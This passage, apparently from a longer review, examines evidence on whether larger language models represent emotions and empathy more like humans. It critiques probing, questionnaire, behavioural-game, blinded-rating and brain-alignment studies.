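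Longer activations also make overfitting easier, especially with small datasets. Keeman had 96 emotional vignettes, far fewer than the number of values in each activation. Zhang and Zhong had plenty of texts, but their probe was a small neural network, and Hewitt and Liang found that this type of probe could memorise random tags almost as well as it learned real ones. Zhang and Zhong didn't run a control task, so part of the gain may reflect what the probe could learn from a richer input.

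The labels are a further problem because they came from another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, which also wrote or rewrote more than half of the emotional texts. The direct questions used the same instruction that had produced the labels, so "accuracy" partly means agreement with a larger Qwen model. This could help explain why Qwen gained more per doubling than Llama. Qwen still gained 2.5 points per doubling from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so its smaller starting size doesn't explain the difference. Llama improved too, so resemblance to the labelling model can't fully explain the gains with size.

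Some of the labels are also wrong. For example, the paper presents "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as an example of sadness. Errors like this limit how well any model can score, and could make improvement appear to level off when it hasn't.

The choice of layer can change which model scores higher. The probe reached 77.6% halfway through Llama-3B, slightly better than its 77.2% at the end of Llama-8B. Zhang and Zhong didn't report results for the larger model's middle layers, which may well be higher still. Their comparison measures the information still present at the final layer, where a model predicts the next word, and models of different sizes may lose different amounts before that point.

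The choice of layer can matter even more when researchers look for emotion words. Hollowell converted each emotion vector into a ranking of the 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the typical emotion's own word ranked in the top 10,000 from the first layer, but in the 27-billion-parameter models it didn't get there until layer 23 of 46. Comparing only early layers would therefore make the largest models look worst on this measure.

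Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27-billion-parameter one from scratch. The small models may have inherited emotional distinctions that they wouldn't have learned without distillation, which would make the effect of size look smaller. The Llama comparison mixes two releases, 3.1 and 3.2. Keeman's study compares two sizes of Llama with a larger model from a different family, Gemma.

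Assistant training also affects probe results. In Keeman's results, probe scores fell more for the tuned model than for the base model at every size when the emotion words were absent. At 1 billion parameters, the tuned model's drop was 2 points larger, a wider gap than any between the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. A company may also tune its small and large models differently, so comparing base models is a safer way to measure the effect of size.

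### One model during training

Following a single model through training keeps its size fixed, which helps separate the effect of size from the effect of data. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 at 37 points early in its training. The probes had to distinguish sentences that differed by one word, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food".

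This difference in sentiment became decodable by step 2,000, when the model had been trained on about 4 billion of its eventual 2.2 trillion or so tokens, around 0.2% of its training. Moral distinctions that depended on combining words became decodable later, at around step 5,000. For example, one pair of sentences describes somebody lying to their parents either to protect or to humiliate a younger brother.

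These results suggest that a model can separate pleasant wording from unpleasant without being large or training on much text, which helps explain why even small models score so well on simple emotional tests. They also make unequal training data a serious problem for harder tests, because when a larger model was also trained on more text, either its size or the extra text could explain why it differs from a smaller one.

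Reblitz-Richardson was mainly interested in moral language and noticed that probe accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat. To measure what happened afterwards, he added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that brought accuracy below 60%:

σ* = min{σ : accuracy(*h* + ε) < 0.6}, where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ

A representation with higher noise tolerance either separates the two groups more widely or encodes the difference between them in more places. Noise tolerance can change even when probe accuracy doesn't. After further training on three different collections of text, the model's best probe accuracy was 74% or 75% each time, but its average noise tolerance ranged from 5.6 to 7.4.

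Researchers could use the same measure to compare models of different sizes when every probe scores 100%, as long as they scale the noise to the activations. In OLMo-2, activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, which made late layers look far more robust than they were. Activation sizes can differ even more between models. Shou and Guan used a steering strength of 15 for Llama and Qwen but needed 3,000 for Gemma.

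### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use a single family of base models in at least five sizes, all trained on the same text and none by distillation. Two sizes are enough to calculate a gain per doubling, but not to show whether the gain is steady or levels off. Pythia, an open family that Reblitz-Richardson suggests for studying training, nearly fits this description. Its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order, although the largest has only 12 billion parameters. Researchers could probe each base model, give them all identical assistant training, and then probe them again.

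Probes should have the same number of inputs in every model. One way to do this is to compress each activation to, say, 256 numbers before fitting a linear probe. Random compression discards a larger share of a long activation than of a short one, so researchers should try several compressed lengths and check that the trend holds. They should also average over a band of layers, as Hollowell recommends for arousal, so that rounding to one layer or another can't create a trend.

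Every model also needs a control property that has nothing to do with emotion, such as the weekday in Shou and Guan's stories. If *E* is the probe's score for emotion and *C* its score for the control, the gain specific to emotion is

(*E*_large − *E*_small) − (*C*_large − *C*_small)

If a larger model raises the probe score for grief from 0.80 to 0.90 and the score for the weekday from 0.80 to 0.88, only 0.02 of the 0.10 gain is specific to grief. The rest would come with any larger model. The two tasks should start out equally difficult, because scores near 1 have less room to rise. Training the probes on randomly assigned labels would separately show how much each can memorise.

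People should write the texts, and people who didn't build the test should label them. The texts should leave out emotion words and be difficult enough that the smallest model scores well below 1. All the models should be tested on the same texts, including the ones they get wrong. Bollepally and colleagues made their word-count comparison on one model. Repeating it at several model sizes would show how much larger models add to what vocabulary alone predicts.

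Even a perfect version of this test would measure only whether a model recognises an emotion. None of the size comparisons above shows how strongly a user's feelings influence what the model does for them. Researchers could test cognitive empathy more directly by writing messages in which the user's feelings differ from the mood of the text, such as a cheerful account of a birthday party that nobody attended, and probing for the user's feelings instead of the text's mood.

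To test empathic concern, researchers could remove the direction that represents the user's distress at each model size and measure how much less likely the model becomes to interrupt a task and help. Removing a random direction would show how much of that change comes from general damage to the model. If larger models recognised the distress in the lonely birthday example more often, but removing the direction reduced their helping no more than it did in smaller models, then size would have improved their understanding without increasing their concern.

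## Comparison with human judgements and behaviour

A probe can show that a model encodes grief, but not that the model processes grief as people do. To test the resemblance, researchers give models and people the same stories, questionnaires or games and compare the answers. This method works even for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't read, but the answers are only indirect evidence of a model's internal representations.

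*Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023) introduced EmotionBench, an early test of this kind with 428 situations that tend to provoke negative emotions such as guilt or jealousy. As *Shachi* (2025) explains, the model fills in a mood questionnaire before and after reading about a situation. The change in its score counts as its emotional response. Five models from OpenAI and Meta generally responded appropriately, but none closely matched the 1,266 responses collected from people.

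Those models are now several generations old. The method also works less well now, because assistants often reply that an AI has no feelings. Newer tests tend to use questions about somebody else's emotion. *CAREBench* (2026) tests models on the appraisals behind an emotion, such as who was responsible for what happened, and includes people's answers for comparison. On responsibility, people scored 0.871, Claude 0.867 and Llama 0.860 for how similar their answers were in meaning to a reference answer. With scores this close, either the models explain emotions about as people do or the measure barely separates good explanations from bad ones.

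### Building a tree of emotions

Psychologists' emotion wheels group specific emotions under broader ones, so that optimism, for example, is a kind of joy. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure in the probabilities that models give to emotion words. They took 5,000 sentences written by GPT-4o, added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded how likely each of 135 emotion words was to come next. For every pair of emotions *a* and *b*, they calculated

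*C*ₐᵦ = Σₙ *Y*ₙₐ *Y*ₙᵦ

where *Y*ₙₐ is the probability of word *a* after sentence *n*. The total is large when the model finds both words plausible for the same sentences. Emotion *a* goes below *b* in the tree if

*C*ₐᵦ / *S*ₐ > *t* and *C*ₐᵦ / *S*ᵦ < *C*ₐᵦ / *S*ₐ

where *S*ₐ is the sum of *a*'s totals with all the emotions and *t* is a threshold. Suppose *S* is 10 for optimism and 40 for joy, and their shared total is 5. The two fractions are 5/10 = 0.5 and 5/40 = 0.125, so with a threshold of 0.3, optimism goes below joy. Joy is usually plausible when optimism is, but optimism is often implausible when joy is plausible.

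Both fractions have the same numerator, so the second condition only requires *S*ᵦ to be larger than *S*ₐ. The "broader" emotion is therefore the one the model rates as plausible more often. This is a reasonable proxy for generality, but it could also place a common word above a rarer near-synonym.

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no meaningful tree of emotions. In Llama 3.1, the summed depth of all the emotions in the tree increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, at every threshold Okawa and colleagues tried. The 70-billion-parameter model also produced a deeper tree than the 8-billion one on Reddit comments, so the difference between those two sizes doesn't depend on using text written by GPT-4o.

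A richer tree does not always match human groupings of emotions more closely. The researchers compared the trees with a 1987 emotion wheel that groups the same words under love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. The correlation between the tree's clusters and the wheel was 0.38 for the smallest Llama model, 0.64 for the middle one (70 billion parameters) and 0.51 for the largest. Correlations based on the number of steps between emotions in the tree were 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55. The paper says that alignment with human psychology strengthens with size, but both measures peak at the middle size. The largest model's lower score may not mean a worse understanding, since it may draw distinctions that the wheel lacks.

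The trees come from the models' outputs. When Okawa and colleagues clustered the models' internal representations of the same emotions, the hierarchies again grew deeper with model size, but the groups differed from those in the psychological literature. They take this as a reason to prefer the output-based tree as a measure of understanding. The difference is also a reason not to infer how a model's activations are organised from its human-like answers.

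The same method recovered a standard wheel of wine aromas from the largest Llama model, which is good evidence that the method works. Because the model cannot smell, the result also suggests that an emotion tree reflects knowledge of how words and situations go together, which a model can have without feeling anything.

The researchers also asked 60 people to sort 135 short scenarios into the six broad emotions. People recognised surprise 56% of the time and the largest Llama model 42%. When the model answered as a member of a demographic group, it made some of the same mistakes as participants from that group. For example, Black participants tended to read fear as anger, and so did the model when it answered as a Black person. But women were more accurate than men, while the model was less accurate when it answered as a woman. Only 16 participants were Black and two were Asian, so the comparisons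 between ethnic groups are weak. This part of the study tested only one model, so it can't show an effect of size.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) made a simpler comparison. They had 20 people and five models rate 766 individual Mandarin nouns and verbs on ten qualities, such as how strongly a word relates to space or how positive it is. More advanced models agreed better with people on every quality except emotion and animacy. The emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive. Even small models make this distinction well, so stronger models may have had little room to improve. Because OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, Hong and colleagues ordered them by outside estimates and treat the order as a rough guide to capability.

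### Standard tests of empathy

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 models tests that psychologists use on people. The table shows some results from a multiple-choice test of which emotion a situation would cause, and from the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which they used to measure affective empathy. The human scores come from earlier studies of two different groups of students.

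| Who answered | Parameters | Emotional understanding | Toronto Empathy Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 24% | 0 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 15% | 1 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 48% | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 54% | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 59% | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unpublished | 73% | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 80% | 14 |
| Psychology students | | 71% | about 44.5 |

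Larger models generally did better on emotional understanding, and the best ones did slightly better than the students. But the three 7-billion-parameter models scored from 15% to 54%, so size explains only part of the difference. Williams and Rosman list 175 or 180 billion parameters for the closed models, but the developers haven't published these numbers, so the trend is based on known sizes only up to 13 billion.

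Another test is to explain why characters in a story say things that aren't literally true, such as a white lie or a double bluff. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all got full marks, and the paper reports that they outperformed the most capable human group, British eight-year-olds. The other human groups were also children, so the result doesn't show that the models understand such stories better than adults do.

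Performance on stories did not always carry over to pictures. In a test of recognising emotions from people's eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and a group of master's students 67%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness 6% of the time.

### What a questionnaire can show

On the Toronto questionnaire, every model scored far below the students. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have strong cognitive empathy and weak affective empathy. Their conclusion about affective empathy depends on how the questionnaire works.

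It has 16 statements about things like getting upset when someone is treated disrespectfully, and people say how often each applies to them, from "never" (0) to "always" (4). Eight of the statements describe a *lack* of empathy, so psychologists reverse their scores. If somebody gives the same answer *k* to every statement, the total is

8*k* + 8(4 − *k*) = 32

whatever *k* is. Random answers also average 32. A model that answered "never" throughout because it has no feelings should therefore score 32, but no model scored above 14 and five scored exactly 0. To get 0 honestly, a model would have to give the most callous possible answer to all 16 statements. It seems more likely that some models refused to answer and the refusals counted as 0, or that something went wrong with the reversed items. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers scored refusals.

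The small rise in these scores with model size is therefore poor evidence that larger models have more affective empathy. The larger models may only have been more likely to answer as though they had feelings.

Even with perfect scoring, the questionnaire would measure how a model describes itself. A developer could train a model to claim that other people's misfortunes disturb it a great deal, and its score would rise even if it treated users as before. Conversely, Ferrara's Qwen model failed to report the pain direction added to it.

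*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Yu and colleagues that examined the pattern of answers to empathy questionnaires instead of the total score. GPT-4's answers separated into cognitive and affective parts, as people's do, while a Llama 3 model's did not. This test is more demanding than a total score, but a model could learn from text which answers usually go together. The two models also come from different companies, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

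Self-reported empathy is a poor guide to behaviour in people too. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2026) describes a study in which 968 people completed two empathy questionnaires, then tried to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble. Questionnaire scores explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathically people wrote.

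### Weaker emotions for outsiders

People tend to empathise less with those outside their own group. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether models reproduce this bias. The researchers used 6,050 real accounts of emotional events, such as feeling sad after dozens of job rejections. The model took on an identity, such as "a white person", and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the person in the account had felt the emotion. The researchers varied the race, nationality or religion of both the model's character and the person in the account, but kept the event the same.

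The models usually predicted stronger emotions for people who belonged to the same group as the character the model was playing. Hou and colleagues measured this gap in standard deviations of the average ratings across pairs of identities. With the default prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's gap for race and ethnicity was 1.73 standard deviations. One standard deviation was 15.37 points, so the model's emotion ratings for the same events were about 27 points higher for members of its character's own group.

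The bias was much weaker in the larger Llama model. Averaged over all groups and prompts, the gap was 2.11 at 8 billion parameters and 0.13 at 70 billion, and for religion the larger model often favoured outsiders slightly. Two smaller models from other companies, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B, had gaps of 0.77 and 1.20, so the bias also depends on how developers train a model. The bias runs in the same direction as in humans, but Hou and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same events, so we don't know which model's gap is closest to the human one.

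The model may be predicting prejudice instead of showing its own. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to stay strictly in character, the gap for nationality grew from 2.40 to 3.78. Its lowest rating for any pair of nationalities came when it played a Palestinian judging an Israeli's emotion. The prejudice in human writing is enough to explain this result, although Millidge's argument also implies more empathy for those who resemble oneself.

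For many uses, the less human-like model would be better. If a hospital used a model to judge how distressed patients are, it would not want their religion to affect the result.

### Emotion and cost in punishing unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared what models and people do when they see someone treated unfairly. In each round of the game, one player divides 30 points with another, who has to accept. An observer with 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer reports how pleasant and how intense their feelings are after seeing the division and again after deciding.

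In total, 1,159 adults took part. The researchers also had four models play 1,017 characters each, based on the age, gender and personality scores of real participants, for a total of 4,068 "agents". The large number of agents makes the averages precise, but the study compares only four models.

People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as though they were following a rule, because their punishment rate jumped as soon as the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. They also reported stronger negative feelings about unfair divisions than people did.

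To measure what drove the decisions, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each choice and calculated how far emotion and cost moved its prediction. Positive numbers in the table mean that the factor pushed the prediction towards punishing, and negative numbers mean that it pushed the prediction away. The last column combines the results for emotion and cost into an overall distance from human behaviour.

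| Who decided | Push from emotion | Push from cost | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 | |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | −0.23 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | −0.18 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | +0.14 | 19.0 |

Emotion influenced three of the models at least twice as much as it influenced people, and cost deterred all four models less than it deterred people. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. GPT-3.5 was the closest to people in how much emotion influenced it, but the newer models were closer overall because their response to cost was more like people's.

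Model size doesn't explain the ranking. The paper lists the two DeepSeek models at almost the same size, 671 and 658 billion parameters, but R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason before answering, was closer to people. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the other two models.

Wu and colleagues found that people and models both punished more when asked to report their emotions, and they take this as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states to make decisions. But the model writes its report first, so the report is in its context when it chooses. A model that has written that it feels terrible about a division could punish the person responsible because that is consistent with the text, without any emotional state behind the choice. Steering an emotion direction and measuring whether punishment changes without a report would be a more convincing test. In the Dictator Game experiments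 on Llama-3.1-8B, changing features linked to sentiment had little effect on giving.

The models' greater willingness to spend points may be partly an artefact of the incentives. People earned very little for each point they kept (0.01 yuan), but the models gained nothing.

Punishment in the game is also weak evidence of empathic concern. It takes money from the unfair player but gives none to the victim, so an observer could punish to uphold a rule without caring how the victim feels.

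*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that emotion sways the moral judgements of larger models less than those of smaller ones. Inducing negative emotions changed Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of how acceptable an act was by three points or more in over 20% of cases, while the ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash rarely changed much. This result and the one from the punishment game can both be right, because the reported emotion in that game was a reaction to the unfairness itself, so a sensible observer should give it some weight.

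Agreement with humans rises much more clearly with model size for moral preferences than for emotion. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with human choices about whom a self-driving car should save. The distance from human preferences was proportional to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was on average about 21% closer to people, although models of the same size still varied considerably. No comparison of empathy with human data covers nearly as many models.

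### Rated more empathic than people

When people don't know who wrote a supportive reply, they tend to rate language models' replies as more empathic than other people's. Kumar and colleagues cite several blinded comparisons with this result. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 effects favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. In the paper's own study, three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for people with a background in psychology.

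*Agentic Large Language Models* warns that raters tend to find longer replies more empathic, regardless of content. Length can't explain this result, because two of the three models wrote shorter replies than the people did.

Like EPITOME scores, these ratings measure expressed empathy, but they rate its quality rather than its likeness to human writing. A model that wrote exactly as people do would have averaged 3.71, so the models' score of 4.2 shows that their replies differed from the human ones in a way that readers liked. Researchers have to compare the replies directly to find out how closely models resemble people.

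Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating someone's feelings and giving advice, in replies from models and humans. They found a template that begins with paraphrasing and validation, then alternates advice and information with reassurance. It fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies but only 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with newer models and popular Reddit comments, it fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the comments.

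In the first study, 17% of the human replies mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, compared with 68% of replies on Reddit and none of the models' replies. A model would have to invent such an experience to mention one.

The tactics that the psychology-trained writers used most were also the ones that the models used most, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models wrote much less like Reddit users who had been through the same thing as the person seeking support. The correlation between the two groups of human writers was only 0.37. Whether a model's empathy is "human-like" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

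Kumar and colleagues found a similar lack of variety. They had four models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8, play the person offering comfort. For each message, they found the most similar message by another writer and scored how different the two were, where 0 means identical in meaning. Conversations by the most empathic tenth of people were more alike (averaging 0.35 to 0.38) than those by randomly chosen people (0.44), but those by the models were far more alike (0.18 to 0.20). The comparison is a little unfair, because each model handled the same situation 20 times and was compared with itself. A person who comforted 20 people over the same job loss would probably repeat themselves too.

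The human conversations also show why a low rating doesn't mean a lack of feeling. After each conversation, people rated themselves highly on showing understanding 87% of the time, but an AI judge agreed in only 9% of cases. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't know how to express it. Short sessions of feedback from an AI coach on what to say, rather than what to feel, raised people's scores by about one standard deviation. If people can feel empathy without expressing it well, and can quickly learn to express it better, we can learn very little from a model's high ratings about whether it has affective empathy.

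Kumar and colleagues note that people feel less heard when they learn that a reply came from an AI, even if the reply is just as good.

These studies weren't designed to test the effect of model size. The three models in the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues had almost identical ratings, and the four in Kumar's were about equally repetitive, although they came from different generations.

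## Comparison with human brain activity

What a person or a model writes is weak evidence of what happens inside them, so some researchers record people's brain activity during a story or video, run the same material through a language model, and measure how closely the model's activations match the recordings. They call this match brain alignment. It tends to rise with model size for ordinary stories. The evidence on emotion is more limited, and a comparison of six model sizes found almost no change in alignment.

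### Predicting a recording from activations

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Suppose a volunteer listens to an audiobook in a scanner. For each word, the researchers have the model's activation *h* and the response *y* that they recorded at one location in the brain. They look for the weights *w* that minimise

Σ (*y* − *w* · *h*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

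The second term discourages large weights, as it does in a logistic regression probe. The researchers fit the weights on most of the audiobook, predict the responses to the rest, and calculate the correlation *r* between the predicted and recorded responses. They repeat this at every location to map where the activations help to predict the brain's response.

Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because volunteers move, their minds wander and scanners drift. Researchers can estimate the effect of this noise by playing the same passage twice. Suppose each recording is a repeatable signal plus noise that varies between playings. The correlation between the two recordings is then the signal's share of the total variance, say 0.16. A model that predicted the signal exactly would correlate with either recording at √0.16 = 0.40, which is the noise ceiling.

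To correct for noise, researchers divide a model's score by the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.40, a model with an *r* of 0.20 gets 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. Squaring this gives 0.25, so the model accounts for a quarter of the variation that repeats.

The correction lets researchers compare brain areas with different amounts of noise. It can't change which of two models scores higher on the same recording, because it divides both scores by the same number. But it helps researchers interpret a plateau. If several large models all score 0.95 after correction, they may have stopped improving because almost nothing is left to predict.

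Researchers can also estimate the ceiling from how well one person's responses predict another's. This would be a questionable choice for empathy, because people differ in how they respond to someone in pain and this method treats those differences as noise.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares brain activity with a model's activations without fitting weights. Suppose people watch clips of a funeral, a break-up and a birthday party. Researchers calculate how similar the brain activity is for each pair of clips, then do the same for the model's activations. If the funeral and the break-up are the most alike in both, and the funeral and the party the least alike, the pairs rank in the same order and the rank correlation is 1. With 100 clips, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to compare.

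Similarity analysis and encoding models can give different results. An encoding model can give large weights to a few grief-related activation values among thousands, whereas similarity analysis usually counts every value equally, so those few would hardly affect the result. A good encoding score therefore shows that relevant information is somewhere in the activations, much as a probe does, while a good similarity score shows that the activations as a whole have a layout like the brain's.

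### Larger models and ordinary stories

*Scale matters*, a paper in the journal eLife, compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters against recordings of human brain activity. The participants listened to a 30-minute story with electrodes on the surface of their brains. Encoding scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount.

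One of the paper's reviewers notes that Antonello and colleagues (2023) and Gao and colleagues (2025) had made broadly similar claims using functional MRI. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, while electrodes measure electrical activity directly and much faster, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on one kind of recording.

The rise in scores with model size may not continue above about 13 billion parameters. The paper describes the scores of the largest models as a plateau, but a reviewer thought readers might see a decline in the same graph. A shortage of data could explain either. A half-hour story contains only about 5,000 words, while a large model represents each word with thousands of numbers, so the regression has little data for each weight. Scores rose when the researchers used more of the story to fit the regression, but this doesn't show that the largest models would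 gain the most from a longer story.

The middle layers usually matched brain activity best. The researchers suggest that a model first builds a general description of meaning and then specialises in choosing the next word. The first phase took about the same number of layers in small and large models. Comparing models at a fixed fraction of their depth could therefore distort the effect of size, as it can with probes.

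Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested whether models and brains process a word in the same order. Their data came from three people who had listened to ten hours of audiobooks during magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. For nine layers of each model, the researchers measured how long after the start of a word the layer best matched brain activity. The "temporal score" is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match. If a shallow layer matches best at 0.3 seconds, a middle layer at 0.4 and a deep layer at 0.5, the score is 1.

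To isolate the effect of size, the researchers compared eight models from the Pythia family, which differ only in size. The temporal score rose from 0.44 in the 14-million-parameter model to 0.96 in the 12-billion-parameter model, although 0.44 was too low to be statistically significant with nine layers. The score's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.87. The ordinary alignment score rose similarly, and both scores levelled off among the largest models.

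This is good evidence for an effect of model size, but it comes from only three listeners, too few for the researchers to calculate error bars across people.

Context had about as large an effect as size. Raugel and colleagues found that the temporal score of a three-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.19 with no preceding text to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. This could matter for empathy, since the meaning of "I'm fine" depends on what came before it.

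### The advantage of longer activations

Larger models have longer activation vectors, which can raise an encoding score as well as a probe's accuracy. If a brain area's response depended equally on ten independent properties of a word, a model whose activations contained four of them could account for 40% of the repeatable variation, giving a corrected score of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. A model whose activations contained seven could reach √0.7 ≈ 0.84. But the three extra properties might be the word's length, frequency and position in the sentence, none of which requires much understanding.

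Testing on new data doesn't remove this advantage, because these properties also help predict responses to new words. Researchers can instead compress every model's activations to the same length. *Scale matters* reports that its results held after compression, but a reviewer noted that larger models' scores seemed to drop more. Some of the larger models' advantage may therefore have come from the length of their activations.

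Raugel and colleagues compressed all activations to 50 numbers and still found that scores rose with model size. However, they ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the model's activations from the brain recordings. A high score therefore means that the recordings can predict the main ways in which the model's activations vary, not that the model accounts for more of the brain's activity.

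Untrained models provide another check because they have as many activations as trained ones but haven't learned anything. A reviewer criticised the first version of *Scale matters* for not including any. Raugel and colleagues included them and found that they matched the brain very poorly, so having many activations isn't enough on its own to produce a good match.

### A map of emotions from millions of choices

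*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu et al., 2025) compared models with brain recordings of emotion. It used 2,180 videos, about five seconds long on average, that provoke emotions ranging from adoration to horror. In each trial, a model chose which of three videos differed most from the other two in emotional effect. Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters), which can process video, made 7.1 million choices. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) made 5.5 million, based on written descriptions of the videos.

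An algorithm then gave each video a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative, that would explain the choices. If *x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ and *x*ₖ are the lists for three videos, the chance of picking *k* as the odd one out is

exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ)]

Suppose *i* and *j* are both funerals and *k* is a puppy. If the product for the two funerals is 2 and the other products are 0, the chance of picking the puppy is e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 0.79. The algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the model's actual choices as likely as possible, with a penalty that keeps most numbers close to zero.

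The prompt didn't list any emotions, but many of the 30 dimensions corresponded to familiar emotions. For example, one of Qwen's dimensions correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how much craving a video made them feel.

The researchers compared these maps with functional MRI recordings of five people who had watched all the videos. They also made maps from human ratings of the videos, one based on 34 categories of emotion and another on 14 dimensions such as valence. Qwen's map matched the brain recordings better than Llama's map, either of the maps made from human ratings, or a map that combined both kinds of rating. Its advantage extended to the temporo-parietal junction, a brain region people use to infer what others think.

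These results do not show that Qwen understands people's feelings better than they do. Only 9 to 17 people rated each video, and their average may poorly reflect what a particular person felt in the scanner. The researchers also simulated the human choices from these ratings instead of having people perform the odd-one-out task.

The similarity analysis may also have been biased towards Qwen. Du and colleagues used only the videos for which an encoding model had best predicted the brain's response, and they don't say what that model was based on. If it was based on Qwen's map, the selection would have favoured Qwen. Qwen also tended to do better in a separate encoding analysis, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole result.

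Qwen also had an advantage over Llama because it processed the videos themselves. Its map matched brain activity particularly well in parts of the visual cortex and in an area that processes motion. It could have done so by grouping videos that look alike. Videos that provoke craving, for instance, presumably tend to show food.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version of the study on 4 December 2026. *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?"), a Chinese newspaper report (Zhao, 2026), describes new controls for this problem. The match with the brain remained after the researchers removed the influence of visual features, motion and general meaning. The report also gives a more modest version of the main claim, that in areas such as the temporo-parietal junction, the multimodal model's map predicted brain activity at least as well as human ratings did.

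### Why choices are different from activations

Using choices avoids some of the problems with activations. Every map has 30 dimensions, so a larger model gets no advantage from longer activation vectors. Researchers don't have to choose a layer, and they can test closed models.

However, choices are less direct evidence of what happens inside the model. The prompt told the model to assume it was an expert "with the ability to feel specific emotions for each video", so its choices may reflect how it would play that role. The layout of the prompt also affected its choices. In early tests, Qwen tended to choose the last of the three videos until the researchers put text between them. Okawa and colleagues found that a model's outputs and its internal representations can group emotions differently, so Qwen's activations might not match the brain as well as its choices do.

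*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* (Suominen, 2026) also used a model's answers. GPT-4 and 519 people rated videos and images on 48 emotions and broader dimensions of feeling. The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether size has an effect.

Du and colleagues didn't test whether larger models match human brain activity better. Qwen matched brain activity better than a Llama model ten times larger, but one model processed videos and the other read descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

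Du and colleagues compared the choices of 22 models, ranging from 25 million to 671 billion parameters, with the simulated human choices and report that agreement rose strongly with size. But the models varied from image classifiers to DeepSeek-R1, so they differed in much more than size. Du and colleagues also report that training on empathy datasets improved agreement.

According to Zhao, the researchers compared about 30,000 real choices made by 100 volunteers with the choices of 17 models for the published version. Real choices are a much better standard than simulated ones, but the study still compares behaviour, not brain activity.

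The maps contain a little information about empathy, because the human ratings included "sympathy" and "empathic pain". One of Llama's dimensions correlated with empathic pain at 0.36. Three others formed a group that the researchers labelled "empathy-related" and described as a response to harmed people and animals. The label fits only loosely, since one of the three was most closely related to boredom. Qwen's map had no such group, yet it matched the brain better than Llama's. A model can therefore match the brain's responses to emotional videos fairly well without representing empathy separately.

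### Model size and the brain's response to pleasantness

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (Radwan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different sizes with brain recordings of emotion. The researchers wrote nine very short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. In the sad story, someone looks through photographs of a dead friend and can no longer remember the friend's voice. The researchers ran 50 paraphrases of each story through a model and averaged the activations for each story. The nine averages differed most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, so the researchers called it the valence axis.

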